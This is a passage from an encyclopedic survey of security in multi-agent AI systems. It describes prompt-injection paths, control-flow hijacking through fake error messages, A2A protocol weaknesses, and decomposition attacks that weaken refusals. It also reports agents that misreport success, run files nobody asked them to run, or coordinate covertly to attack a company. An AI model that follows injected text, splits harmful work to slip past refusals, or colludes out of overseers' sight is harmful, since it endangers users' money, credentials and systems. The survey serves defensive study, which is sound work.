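# Security of coordinated AI models: how groups of models are attacked and used to attack

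## What a group of coordinated models is and where it can be attacked

Multi-agent security is a young branch of computer security that studies how groups of AI models are attacked, how people use such groups to attack others, and how harm can arise inside a group without an attacker. Developers have mostly tested AI models one at a time, by sending a model a harmful request or a document containing malicious instructions and recording the response. Companies now also run groups of models that exchange messages, share notes and hand each other parts of a task. Testing one model alone gives limited information about what happens when it receives another model's output as input.

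### From a chatbot to a group of agents

The language model behind a chatbot is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It can do nothing else on its own, so if a reply contains a bad idea, a person still has to carry it out. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a task. It does this through ordinary software around the model. The developer gives the model descriptions of tools, such as a search function or a mail program. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce its next step. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved* (2025) similarly describes agents as language models with added tools, memory or autonomy, and notes that they inherit all the weaknesses of the underlying model.

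Suppose a small firm runs an office assistant made of five agents. One reads and sends mail, one keeps the calendar, one searches the firm's files and one pays bills through the bank. The fifth is the orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and assigns its parts to other agents. An employee asks the assistant to prepare for Thursday's meeting with a supplier and to pay whatever the firm owes them. The orchestrator gets the recent correspondence from the mail agent, the contract from the file agent and the meeting time from the calendar agent, then tells the payment agent how much to send. All five agents also read and write a shared memory, here a running page of notes, so the payment agent can look up the supplier's account number without querying another agent.

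A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared three common ones. The office assistant is a star, in which every message passes through the orchestrator, so the mail agent never writes directly to the payment agent. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each starts from the previous agent's output. In a mesh, agents write to each other directly and none controls the whole group. Five agents need four links for a star or a chain and ten for a full mesh. For twenty agents, the figures are 19 and 190.

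Each pattern has its own weak point. An attacker who gains control of the orchestrator in a star can reach every other agent. In a chain, agents may summarise or filter information as they pass it on and lose a warning, and in a mesh no agent has the job of watching the whole system. Memory can add routes between agents. The notes page in the office assistant connects the mail agent to the payment agent even though the star keeps them apart, and a diagram of only the message links would miss that route. Hagag and colleagues therefore treat memory as a separate design choice, with drawbacks either way: private memory keeps agents independent but may stop one agent's suspicion from reaching the others, while shared memory can spread a mistaken assumption as easily as a warning.

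### Counting participants

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that can make decisions independently, may hold private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents typically differ in how much autonomy they have. They may pursue their own goals or ones delegated by a person or another agent, and they can adapt to what the others do. Under this definition, two agents that edit the same spreadsheet belong to one system even if they never exchange a message, because each can change what the other reads.

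The definition also separates these groups from older networks of cooperating programs. A conventional payment program accepts an amount and an account number in fixed fields and rejects everything else. The payment agent accepts sentences, and no simple filter can block every sentence that would lead it to send money to the wrong place.

The definition doesn't require different models. Ten copies of one model, each with its own instructions, tools and memory, form a group of ten once their outputs affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the subject, makes this explicit by counting separately addressable participants, which may all run on the same model. It calls these participants "principals", a word other authors reserve for the person or organisation an agent works for. Under this way of counting, a program that asks one model the same question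 ten times and keeps the best answer is a single participant.

Counting this way matters because copies are cheap and share the same flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can spread the vast cost of training a model over millions of running instances. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the next, so if the firm added two more copies of the payment agent and required all three to approve each transfer, it would have far less protection than three independent bookkeepers would provide. Yang and colleagues make the same point about group decisions in general. When members share a model or a source of evidence, their agreement can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is.

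### Entry points and the basic attacks

An attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence a system. For a plain chatbot, that is little more than the box a user types into. For a single agent, it also includes every web page, file and message the agent reads, and every tool it can use. A group adds the links between agents, their shared memory and the rules for how new members join. Schroeder de Witt describes this larger surface as distributed, meaning that the group's security depends on the soundness of the messages and shared memory as well as on how well each agent resists attack. Yang and colleagues map these entry points to the harms that follow.

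Two kinds of attack recur in the literature. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who may wrap the request in a story, an argument or an odd encoding. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows. The attacker is usually whoever wrote the material, not the user. The attack works because a model receives both its user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as text, and has no dependable way to tell which to obey. Usage of the term varies. Schroeder de Witt calls the hidden kind indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct kind, typed in by the user, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

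In the office assistant, an injection might start in an email made to look as if it came from the supplier. The email contains a line about a new bank account, phrased as an instruction to whatever software processes the message. The mail agent includes the new account in its summary. The orchestrator receives the summary from another agent in the group and writes the number into the shared notes, and the payment agent, which never received the email, uses it. No agent has received a request that looks harmful. By the time the text reaches an agent with access to money, it no longer shows that it came from outside the firm, the one feature that might have exposed the attack. According to Yang and colleagues, the damage an attack can do depends on which agents it reaches and what permissions are available through them.

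Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve whatever a study defines as success. The rate can vary widely with that definition. Hagag and colleagues gave a single agent, built on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, 100 harmful tasks to carry out in a web browser. It refused 75 at the planning stage and one more after it had started. It took some harmful action without finishing the task in 14 cases, and finished the task in 10. The success rate is 10% if only completed tasks count and 24% if any harmful action does. The stages matter even more for groups, because one agent may accept a task that another later refuses. Studies also need to measure performance on harmless tasks, because a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The same agent completed 92.9% of 42 harmless browser tasks.

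### Target, tool or self-organised attacker

In the false invoice example, the group is the target. The firm and its agents serve legitimate ends, and an outsider looks for a way in. Most laboratory work on injections that spread and on dishonest members studies this situation.

Human attackers can also use a group of models as a tool. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts the case of GTG-1002, a hacking group whose espionage campaign the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Anthropic's model Claude split the campaign into parts that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. This is a decomposition attack, in which a harmful task is split into harmless-looking parts that go to one or more models. The safeguards failed because they checked each part separately. Protecting the agents from outsiders would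 not have helped, since the hackers had set up the agents themselves.

In the remaining situation, agents form a group and attack without being ordered to. The main case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had coordinated through channels nobody intended for them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson and the agents themselves call the group a swarm, meaning a multi-agent system in which many agents divide work and share information towards a common goal. A swarm need not be malicious, and a company may well deploy one on purpose.

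The three cases can look identical to the victim. Schroeder de Witt separates them by the source of the intent, which may be a person's explicit objective, behaviour that the agents learned in training, or a mixture in which a person sets the goal and the agents choose the means. The source determines where a remedy has to go. Access controls may stop a criminal customer but do nothing about agents whose training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The cases can also overlap. For example, an attacker who takes over the office assistant could use its mail agent to deceive the firm's customers, which would make the group both target and tool.

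### Where the field came from

Computer scientists have studied networks with faulty or lying members since at least the early 1980s. The guarantees from this work generally assume messages with fixed meanings and members that follow a known protocol. Hagag and colleagues doubt that such guarantees apply directly to agents that write free text to each other.

The field's current name comes from *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety*, a workshop held in New Orleans on 16 December 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Mehta (2023) wrote in the call for papers, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, that it was being held because people in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation outlined a forthcoming report in his keynote there, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2023).

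Hammond and colleagues published that report in February 2025. It covers more than security. Its authors sort failures into three modes: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all; and collusion, in which agents coordinate for a shared end against the interests of the people or system they serve. Behind these they place seven risk factors:

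- information asymmetries, where agents know different things;
- network effects, where a small change in the members or their links alters the behaviour of the whole;
- selection pressures, which favour undesirable behaviour in training or in the market;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that appear only at the level of the group;
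- multi-agent security itself, which covers new methods of attack, available only to many agents together, and new surfaces to attack.

Schroeder de Witt, one of the workshop's organisers and a co-author of the Hammond report, published *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda for the field, in May 2025. A much enlarged version appeared in April 2026. Its catalogue of threats explicitly includes attacks that interaction between agents makes possible but that few people, if any, have yet carried out, so a threat's inclusion doesn't show that it is common. Anderson argues that the incidents of the past year have borne out several of these warnings. He works for the foundation that published the Hammond report, but the incidents are public.

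### The claim that safe parts need not make a safe whole

Both works rest on the claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group. A single example is enough to show that this is possible, and Hammond and colleagues supply one from driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, then gave both the same road scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Neither convention is dangerous on its own. But the experimenters chose two rules that clash, and no attacker took part, so the result doesn't indicate how often deployed agents would fail together or how well they would withstand an attack.

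Measurements so far are mixed on whether groups are *usually* less secure than a lone agent. In most of the arrangements that Hagag and colleagues tried, attacks succeeded more often than against a lone agent, in one case 3.8 times as often. A few arrangements did better than the lone agent, and none was safest in every case. In tests of newer models with the *ORBIT* (2026) framework, the effect depended heavily on the model. Attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded 17% of the time when it worked alone, 22% in a mesh and 36% in a star. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 3% in a star and zero in a mesh, a difference small enough to be chance. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that designers might make a group more robust than any single agent, for example by having one member catch another's mistakes. Adding an agent to the office assistant to check every account number against the signed contract would have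 stopped the false payment.

A failure inside a group is also weak evidence that the group caused it. If the mail agent would have obeyed the hidden instruction while working alone, the other four agents did not cause the failure. Yang and colleagues propose running the same attack again with the link between the agents removed. The part of the failure that disappears is the interaction effect, and only that part is evidence that the group caused the failure. This comparison does not work for collusion, because agents cannot collude without the link. Researchers studying collusion have to compare groups that keep the link and differ in some other respect.

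## Tracing an attack from its entry point to the harm

In the false invoice example, one line of a stranger's email led to a payment after passing through the mail agent, the orchestrator and the shared notes. A success rate for that attack would not show the firm where it could have stopped it. Yang and colleagues therefore describe an attack as a path with three parts: the attacker's starting position, the interactions that spread the attacker's influence through the group, and the resulting harm. They used these parts to sort the works in their survey. Their main findings rest on 115 works that had passed peer review or had at least ten citations, and they use the other 82 mostly to show where research is heading.

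### Positions, interactions and harms

An attacker can start from one of four positions. An external attacker controls only content or services outside the group, such as an email or a web page. A user-level attacker works through the same interface as a legitimate user. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the message router, the memory store or the monitoring software. Attackers in the same position can differ in what they can do. For example, a member attacker who controls the payment agent can do far more harm than one who controls the calendar agent.

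The attacker's influence then crosses one or more of six kinds of interaction:

- admission, when a user, agent, document or message enters the group;
- message transfer, when one agent sends information to another;
- state propagation, when something an agent writes into a memory, plan or summary affects another agent or a later task;
- delegated action, when an agent uses a tool, password or permission because of what it has received;
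- collective commitment, when separate outputs become one group decision, for instance through a vote;
- detection and intervention, when a monitor blocks, isolates or reverses something.

The false invoice crossed the first four. Monitoring is on the list because an attacker can also interfere with the monitor.

An attack can cause one or more of seven harms. Containment fails when an attacker's influence continues outside the agent or context it first reached. Agents lose their independence when they coordinate secretly or rely on the same poisoned source. A group decision can be corrupt even if every message behind it is true. The group's goal is compromised when interaction pushes the work past an authorised limit. Confidentiality fails when protected information, such as the system's design, reaches an agent or outsider with no right to it. A transitive authorisation failure occurs when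 a permission passes from agent to agent and is used for a purpose that whoever granted it never approved. Service is lost when an attack blocks or uses up resources that other agents need.

Yang and colleagues found eight recurring combinations. The last column of the table counts the established works they cite as representative evidence for each.

| Path | Attacker's position | Interactions crossed | Harm | Established works cited |
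|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that become harmful when combined | External or user | Admission, messages, group decisions | Corrupt decision, misused permission | 10 |
| Spread and persistence | External or member | Admission, messages, stored state | Failed containment | 11 |
| Manipulated routing or roles | Member or infrastructure | Admission, messages, group decisions | Failed containment, corrupt decision, misused permission | 7 |
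| Coordinated or manipulative members | Member | Messages, group decisions | Lost independence, corrupt decision | 13 |
| Goal steering | Member | Messages, stored state, group decisions | Changed goal | **Thin:** 4, all indirect |
| Leaks between agents | User, member or infrastructure | Messages, stored state, delegated action | Lost confidentiality | 11 |
| Misused delegation | External or member | Messages, stored state, delegated action | Misused permission | 10 |
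| Interference with shared resources | Member or infrastructure | Messages, delegated action, monitoring | Loss of service | **Thin:** 1 |

There is little evidence of goal steering, partly because Yang and colleagues count a study only if it names the protected goal and shows that other agents pushed the work past a stated boundary. Worse answers or drift off topic do not qualify. For shared resources, the one direct demonstration is CORBA, an attack in which agents stop working and spread the blockage to other agents.

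The counts depend on what researchers chose to publish, so a path that criminals prefer could have a low count. Many of the tests also keep the same members and links throughout a run, whereas a deployed group may add agents or change permissions during a task. One harm can lead to another, for example when a false statement spreads, wins a vote and then triggers a payment, but Yang and colleagues assembled that chain from separate papers, and no single study has demonstrated all of it.

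The labels in the table also describe consequences, not causes, so two attacks that both end in a misused permission may have nothing else in common. A record of the path shows where the harm travelled, but it does not measure the interaction effect.

### Control-flow hijacking step by step

The control flow of a group is the order in which its agents act. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how outside content can redirect this order until an agent with a powerful tool does what the attacker wants. In the simplest case, a user asks a group to show the contents of a file, perhaps a saved email attachment. The attacker has put a program and a false error message in the file.

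1. The orchestrator asks the file agent to read the file. The user requested this, and reading files is the file agent's job.
2. The file agent returns the text it found, which looks like an error report stating that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The agent has reported the contents accurately.
3. The orchestrator treats the text as news of a failed step and turns to the agent that can run code. Trying another method after an error is part of normal operation.
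4. The code agent runs the file because the orchestrator asked it to, and the program gives the attacker remote control of the user's computer.

Each agent has a plausible reason for its step because it judges only the request it receives. As the agents pass requests along, they lose the information that would expose the attack. By the third step, nothing reliably shows that the file's author wrote the error report. The user's purpose is also lost, since the user wanted to see some text but the code agent receives an order to run a program. The user allowed the group to run code for the user's own tasks, but the group has used that permission to run a stranger's program.

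Yang and colleagues trace the same path in CFH-Hard, a version of the attack from later work by Jha, Triedman and others. In this version, the last agent may run code or send email. An external attacker gets content into the system, trusted agents pass it on in messages, and a delegated action ends in a transitive authorisation failure. If the orchestrator writes the false error into a plan that later steps rely on, the path also includes stored state.

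Computer scientists have known the underlying weakness since the 1980s as the confused deputy problem, in which a program with a permission is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Groups of agents are exposed to it because they exchange both the material they are working on and reports on their progress. The reports determine which agent acts next, and hijacking disguises material as a report. This is still a prompt injection in a broad sense, but the agent that reads the instruction only has to pass it on, not obey it.

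### How often hijacking succeeds

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. They used two OpenAI models and two Google models, all released in 2024. In the main experiment, the user asked the group to visit a web page, and the visit led the group to download the attacker's file. The researchers ran each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three false error messages ten times, so most of the rates below come from 60 runs. They altered the code agent to leave a marker when it would have run the program, and counted the markers.

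| Group | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Magentic-One and Selector are both orchestrators, but only Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task. The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for the five groups, though most of these do not match the plain means of the rates in the table. Round-Robin uses a fixed speaking order and has no orchestrator to deceive, yet its rates are among the highest, probably because the code agent still gets its turn and can see the false error in the conversation.

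When users directly asked groups built on GPT-4o to run a harmful program, the groups refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When hijacked, groups built on the same model ran it in 58% to 90% of cases. Training the model to refuse harmful requests had done little against a request that no longer looked harmful. The Gemini models are weaker evidence for this, because their groups ran the program in roughly 40% of cases even when asked directly. Three older injection texts, which tried to give an agent orders directly, worked in at most 1% of the runs where the researchers tested them.

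Triedman and colleagues did not test a lone agent with the same file reader, code tool and false error, so their figures cannot separate the effect of interaction between agents from a single agent's susceptibility to the attack. Their logs contain better evidence that interaction matters. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote some itself, adding a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into its output, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Another group finished a harmless task, then explored the folder unasked and ran a malicious file it found there.

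Success depended heavily on how the content arrived. A file already on the user's computer worked in 58% to 77% of runs on AutoGen and Crew AI but only 3% on MetaGPT. On AutoGen, the only framework tested this way, a single web page containing both the false error and the program worked about 20% of the time, and a screenshot with no readable text worked about 30% of the time. The researchers also tried to make Crew AI collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker, which takes more steps. Depending on the models, this worked in 23% to 65% of runs when the instructions came from a local file and in 3% to 27% when they came from the web.

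### Messages altered in transit

Hijacking requires an agent to read the attacker's text and repeat it, but an attacker who can intercept messages between agents can alter them directly. Suppose the mail agent sends the correct account number and someone who controls the message router changes two digits. The payment agent then follows a legitimate instruction with the wrong account number. Neither agent is compromised, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

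Yang and colleagues cite two bodies of work, communication red-teaming and MAST, in which attackers intercept or rewrite messages without altering the models that send or receive them. Their paper classifies these attacks as manipulated routing. A related attack, CIA, infers which models in the group are connected, which could help an attacker choose the most valuable link to target.

A digital signature would expose the altered account number, because it lets the receiver detect that a message has changed since it was sent. It does nothing against hijacking, because the file agent really did send the text. Signatures and similar integrity checks also help only when they are switched on. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) tested competing message standards and found that ACP, one of the more flexible, suffered integrity failures and data theft when run in its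 less strict settings.

### Tests of agent-to-agent protocols

Within one firm, a developer can decide which agents take part and what each may do. When agents from different owners work together, they need a protocol, a shared set of rules for finding one another, logging in, and exchanging tasks and results. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in, and other agents use the card to decide which agents to give work to.

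*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents six attacks that together cover every stage of an A2A exchange. Some tamper with the supply chain, meaning the outside agents and components a system takes in. Others exploit gaps in the protocol's logic.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for security gaps that remain when everyone follows version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, including the attacker. They assumed that every optional safeguard was turned on. They used a language model to help convert the specification into a diagram of 37 states and 76 possible moves between them, then searched it for sequences of moves that lead to harm. Automated checks let through 16 candidates. The researchers confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and found one duplicate.

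In one of the 11 findings, the A2A protocol itself hides where a request came from. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B, which passes it on to agent C. Agent C needs a password for an outside service, and its request travels back up the chain. A2A identifies each agent only to its immediate neighbours, so the user sees a request from A and cannot tell which agent needs the password or why. If B is dishonest, it can save the password on its way to C and reuse it later. Two other findings concern permissions that the protocol never checks. A signature on an Agent Card proves who published the card, but not that the agent has the skills it lists. Also, any logged-in client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it and receive an answer based on that client's private history.

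Lotfi and colleagues checked three of the weaknesses in formal models, where adding the missing rule removed the problem. They did not attack working groups of agents, so there are no success rates. They reported the two most severe findings to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far attacks of this kind get with recent models. The attacker is an ordinary member with no special privileges. The study used 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in one thing the attacker controlled. The tasks ran on A2A, the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which has a central coordinator. All the agents in a run used the same model, either MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra.

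The study distinguishes an attack's entry into a group of models from the harm it causes. In one finance task, a coordinator has to find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. A dishonest service describes itself so that the coordinator chooses it as the source of that information. The study counts this as a local success. Harm follows only if the agent handling the payments trusts the service's answer. If that agent checks the approval records and keeps the payments on hold, the attack has entered the group but caused no harm.

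Local success rates were often above 90%, but the share of local successes that led to harm ranged from 7% to 100%. On ANP, results carrying claims that the sender had no authority to make succeeded locally in 89% to 97% of cases, but only 7% to 19% of those successes changed the outcome. Attacks that sent a task to the wrong recipient succeeded locally less often on ANP and BCS, in 48% to 67% of cases, but 93% to 100% of those successes caused harm. For GLM-5.2 on ANP, misrouting led to roughly 67 harmful outcomes per 100 tasks and unauthorized claims to roughly 7, even though unauthorized claims had the higher local success rate.

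Later agents explain much of the difference. They asked for evidence, rechecked the task's rules and sometimes wrote scripts to verify a claim, but they seldom checked misrouted tasks this way. In the hijacking experiments, by contrast, later agents mostly finished the attacker's work. How often later agents prevented harm also depended on the protocol. On A2A, 89% to 92% of the accepted false claims still led to harm, even with 2026 models. These tests differ from Triedman's because the attacker was a member of the group and the harms were simulated business decisions. The same model ran the agents and judged the results, so its judgments may share the agents' mistakes.

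Investigating an attack requires the same information as stopping one. Liu and colleagues gave a model the records of harmful runs and asked it to identify the agent responsible. They scored it from 0 to 100%, deducting marks when it missed responsible agents or blamed others. With only the protocols' own logs, the average score was 29.7%, and on ANP it was zero. When the researchers added records of which agent was chosen, what it received and how it used what it received, the average rose to 95.5%.

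They also tried a guard that checks, at each handover, whether information has the authority for its proposed use, and passes any restriction on to the next agent. In 195 pairs of finance tasks run on MiniMax-M3, average local success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of successes that caused harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of task pairs that ran to completion also fell, from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and to 76.7% in the worst case. Ordinary content filters seem less suitable. Liu and colleagues report that NeMo Guardrails, a filter made by NVIDIA, gave limited protection against attacks specific to groups in the A2ASecBench tests.

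### The OWASP guide and its extension

Developers who want to find weaknesses before building a system usually start from a checklist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, has one for groups of agents, the *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. It sorts threats by system layer and includes misused tools, poisoned memory, manipulated intent and rogue agents. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 more classes of threat. They judged that the guide partly covered seven of these and omitted the other ten.

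Several additions match paths in the table. In unsafe delegation, an agent meant only to check work inherits permission to carry it out. In covert coordination, a planning agent and a checking agent develop a shared signal that gets past a content filter. The third is a decomposition attack spread over several agents. Both the extension and Yang and colleagues locate the danger in the interactions between agents, where a list organised by component can miss it.

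The extension and Yang and colleagues' table differ in what they include. The extension includes failures with no attacker, such as a task whose meaning shifts a little each time one agent explains it to the next. Yang and colleagues would count that as a security failure only if it broke a stated protection. The extension is also meant to cover threats that nobody has yet seen, such as a flaw hidden in a model's weights that lets copies of the model coordinate in secret, while Yang and colleagues require published work behind each path. A developer could use the longer list to decide what to look for and the table to see which of those threats researchers have demonstrated.

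One of the ten missing threats comes from the defences. Some monitors rewrite messages between agents to remove suspicious instructions or break up hidden signals, which is technically what an intercepting attacker does. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a filter that cleans up a database query and drops an important detail, so the database returns wrong or sensitive data.

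## How dividing work among agents weakens refusals

Most of the attacks described so far came from someone other than the user, but the user can also be the attacker. When a user makes a harmful request, the agents that do the work may receive only fragments of it, and a fragment may contain nothing to refuse.

### How a request loses its purpose

Hagag and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a phishing email that impersonates a vendor and mentions an invented meeting to get a manager to hand over sensitive project details. GPT-4o refuses when it works alone. But when it runs as an orchestrator with four specialists, it tells one to fill in the address, subject line and message, and another to click the send button. The email goes out after four instructions. The message reads like ordinary business mail to an agent that doesn't know the vendor is fake.

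In this star, the software gives each specialist a new context at every step, containing only the orchestrator's latest instruction. The context leaves out the user's request and the other specialists' results unless the orchestrator copies them in. An outside attacker can get a similar effect by manually dividing a request among separate models, but here the group divides it.

The orchestrator receives the full request, so missing context cannot fully explain why dividing work weakens refusals. The orchestrator must also refuse less often than the same model does alone. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in some but not all of the six models they tested. They gave each model 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then with a second copy of itself to delegate to. Qwen3-Max refused 57% of the tasks alone and 18% when it could delegate, while DeepSeek-V3.2's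 refusals fell from 41% to 10%. The delegating model's instructions also pressured it to finish, for instance with a deadline, so delegation may not explain the whole drop. But when the researchers kept the pressure and added a warning that logs would trace the second copy's actions back to the delegating model, DeepSeek's refusals returned to 41%. The warning contained nothing new about the tasks, so the model could probably recognise the harm without it.

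A group of agents may complete a harmful request even if one of them refuses. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) traced one harmful request through two groups, and both completed it. In the group built with Magentic-One, the orchestrator detected the malicious intent, but the agent that did the work lacked that context and carried on. In the group built with LangGraph, another framework, the orchestrator didn't detect the intent and passed on the full request. One agent refused, so the orchestrator gave the job to another agent, which finished it.

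*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally proves that two agents can form an unsafe group even if each is safe on every input.

### Thirteen designs on the same tasks

Hagag and colleagues kept the tasks and scoring rules fixed and changed only the design of the system. The tasks were 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful desktop tasks. The 13 designs were a single agent, six star layouts, a chain, a mesh and four variants that gave agents more memory. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training.

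The researchers sorted each attempt into the same four outcomes as in the lone agent's browser test: refused in planning, refused in execution, partly harmful, or harmful task completed.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed under the nine designs without extra memory.

| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, broad plan | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
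| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one step at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, refusals became less common when agents specialised. With two specialists, the refusal rate in planning fell from 75% to 40%, and the specialists refused only another 2%. The groups with specialists also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks (95% to 98%, against 93% for the lone agent), so a developer who tested only performance would have counted the change as an improvement.

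Simple delegation had the opposite effect on the same tasks. With one executor and a broad or detailed plan, completed harm fell from 10% to 5%. Chance could explain that difference of five tasks, but the other outcomes improved by much more. With a broad plan, refusals in planning rose from 75% to 94%, and the share of attempts with any harmful action fell from 24% to 6%. Hagag and colleagues suggest that it helps to have one agent reason about the task during planning. In the third executor design, the orchestrator issued one action at a time, much as it did with specialists, yet it still refused 82% of the tasks in planning. Small instructions alone therefore don't explain the specialists' poor result. Spreading the tools over several agents also matters, but the study does not isolate why.

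On code tasks, every group, including the simple ones, did worse than the lone agent. The chain was the worst, completing 68 of 160 harmful tasks, while GPT-4o alone completed 15. The chain's agents design, code, review and test in turn, as a software team might, and Hagag and colleagues think that a harmful request passed along this way looks like a legitimate specification. Refusals during planning fell from 84% to 8%. Agents in the chain refused 26% of the tasks after work had begun, which made up for some of the lost refusals. In the star with three specialists, the figure was 39%.

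Dividing the work among more specialists did not consistently increase completed harm. In the code stars, it fell from 25.6% with two specialists to 17.5% with four. The researchers point out that several coding specialists could run Python, an overlap that may have given the group more chances to catch a problem. When there were four browser specialists, they had no such overlap because each could perform only one kind of action.

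### Topology and shared memory

In the mesh, the agents could see the user's goal, which may be why it completed only 7% of the harmful browser tasks, fewer than any other group of specialists and slightly fewer than the lone agent. It also completed only 81% of the ordinary tasks. The star was the riskiest of the three topologies on browser tasks but the least risky on code and desktop tasks, where the chain was the riskiest.

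Giving every agent the full history of actions and reasoning mostly didn't reduce harm, though it should have helped if agents fail to refuse because they lack context. Completed harm rose from 31% to 33% in the browser star and from 17.5% to 23.8% in the code star, but fell from 20.6% to 15% in the code mesh. Shared history can expose a harmful pattern, but it can also give an agent what it needs to finish the task, and Hagag and colleagues think the balance depends on the task and on the model's training. The best case for sharing is the browser mesh, which completed 97.6% of ordinary tasks with full shared memory, up from 81%, while harm rose only from 7% to 8%. With sharing, it was better than the lone agent at ordinary work and no more dangerous in this test.

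The desktop results cover too few tasks for fine comparisons. The lone agent's 4.5% and the chain's 15.9% are two and seven tasks out of 44. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally safe designs would show a gap at least that wide about 16% of the time. Hagag and colleagues describe the desktop mesh as part of their clearest case of harm from memory, but its rise from 13.6% to 18.2% as agents saw more is a rise from six tasks to eight. GPT-4o also completed only one of 50 ordinary desktop tasks alone and none in any group, so inability may have kept some of the harm down.

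Scoring errors are another reason to ignore gaps of a few points. Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers reviewed the cases flagged as doubtful. They then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the recorded result in 7% of those they checked. They corrected every error they found, but the unchecked logs may contain errors at a similar rate. Errors at that rate could not explain the large differences, such as 10% against 38% on browser tasks and 9.4% against 42.5% on code tasks.

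### When the user is innocent

Dividing work among agents can also weaken their resistance to fraud aimed at their user. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested attackers who control only web pages. They compared a single agent with every tool to a group of seven agents: a dispatcher, a credential manager that was the only agent able to read the user's saved passwords, and five specialists that could delegate to one another. Both setups used the same model, tools and browser.

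In the Vault Mirage attack, the user asks the system to reply to an email and visit the product link in it. The link opens a fake Amazon login page at an address that does not belong to Amazon. In the group of agents, the shopping specialist identifies the site by its Amazon heading and requests the Amazon login from the credential manager, which enters it without checking the address. An attack counted as a full success only if the attacker's server received the real username and password.

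Malla and Siby ran this attack 288 times, with 12 runs for each combination of model, design and condition. The conditions were ordinary instructions, instructions with added security rules, and a mode in which agents plan before they act. The attacker got the full login in 241 of the 288 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 leaked it in at least 92% of runs under either design, so dividing the work made little difference for them.

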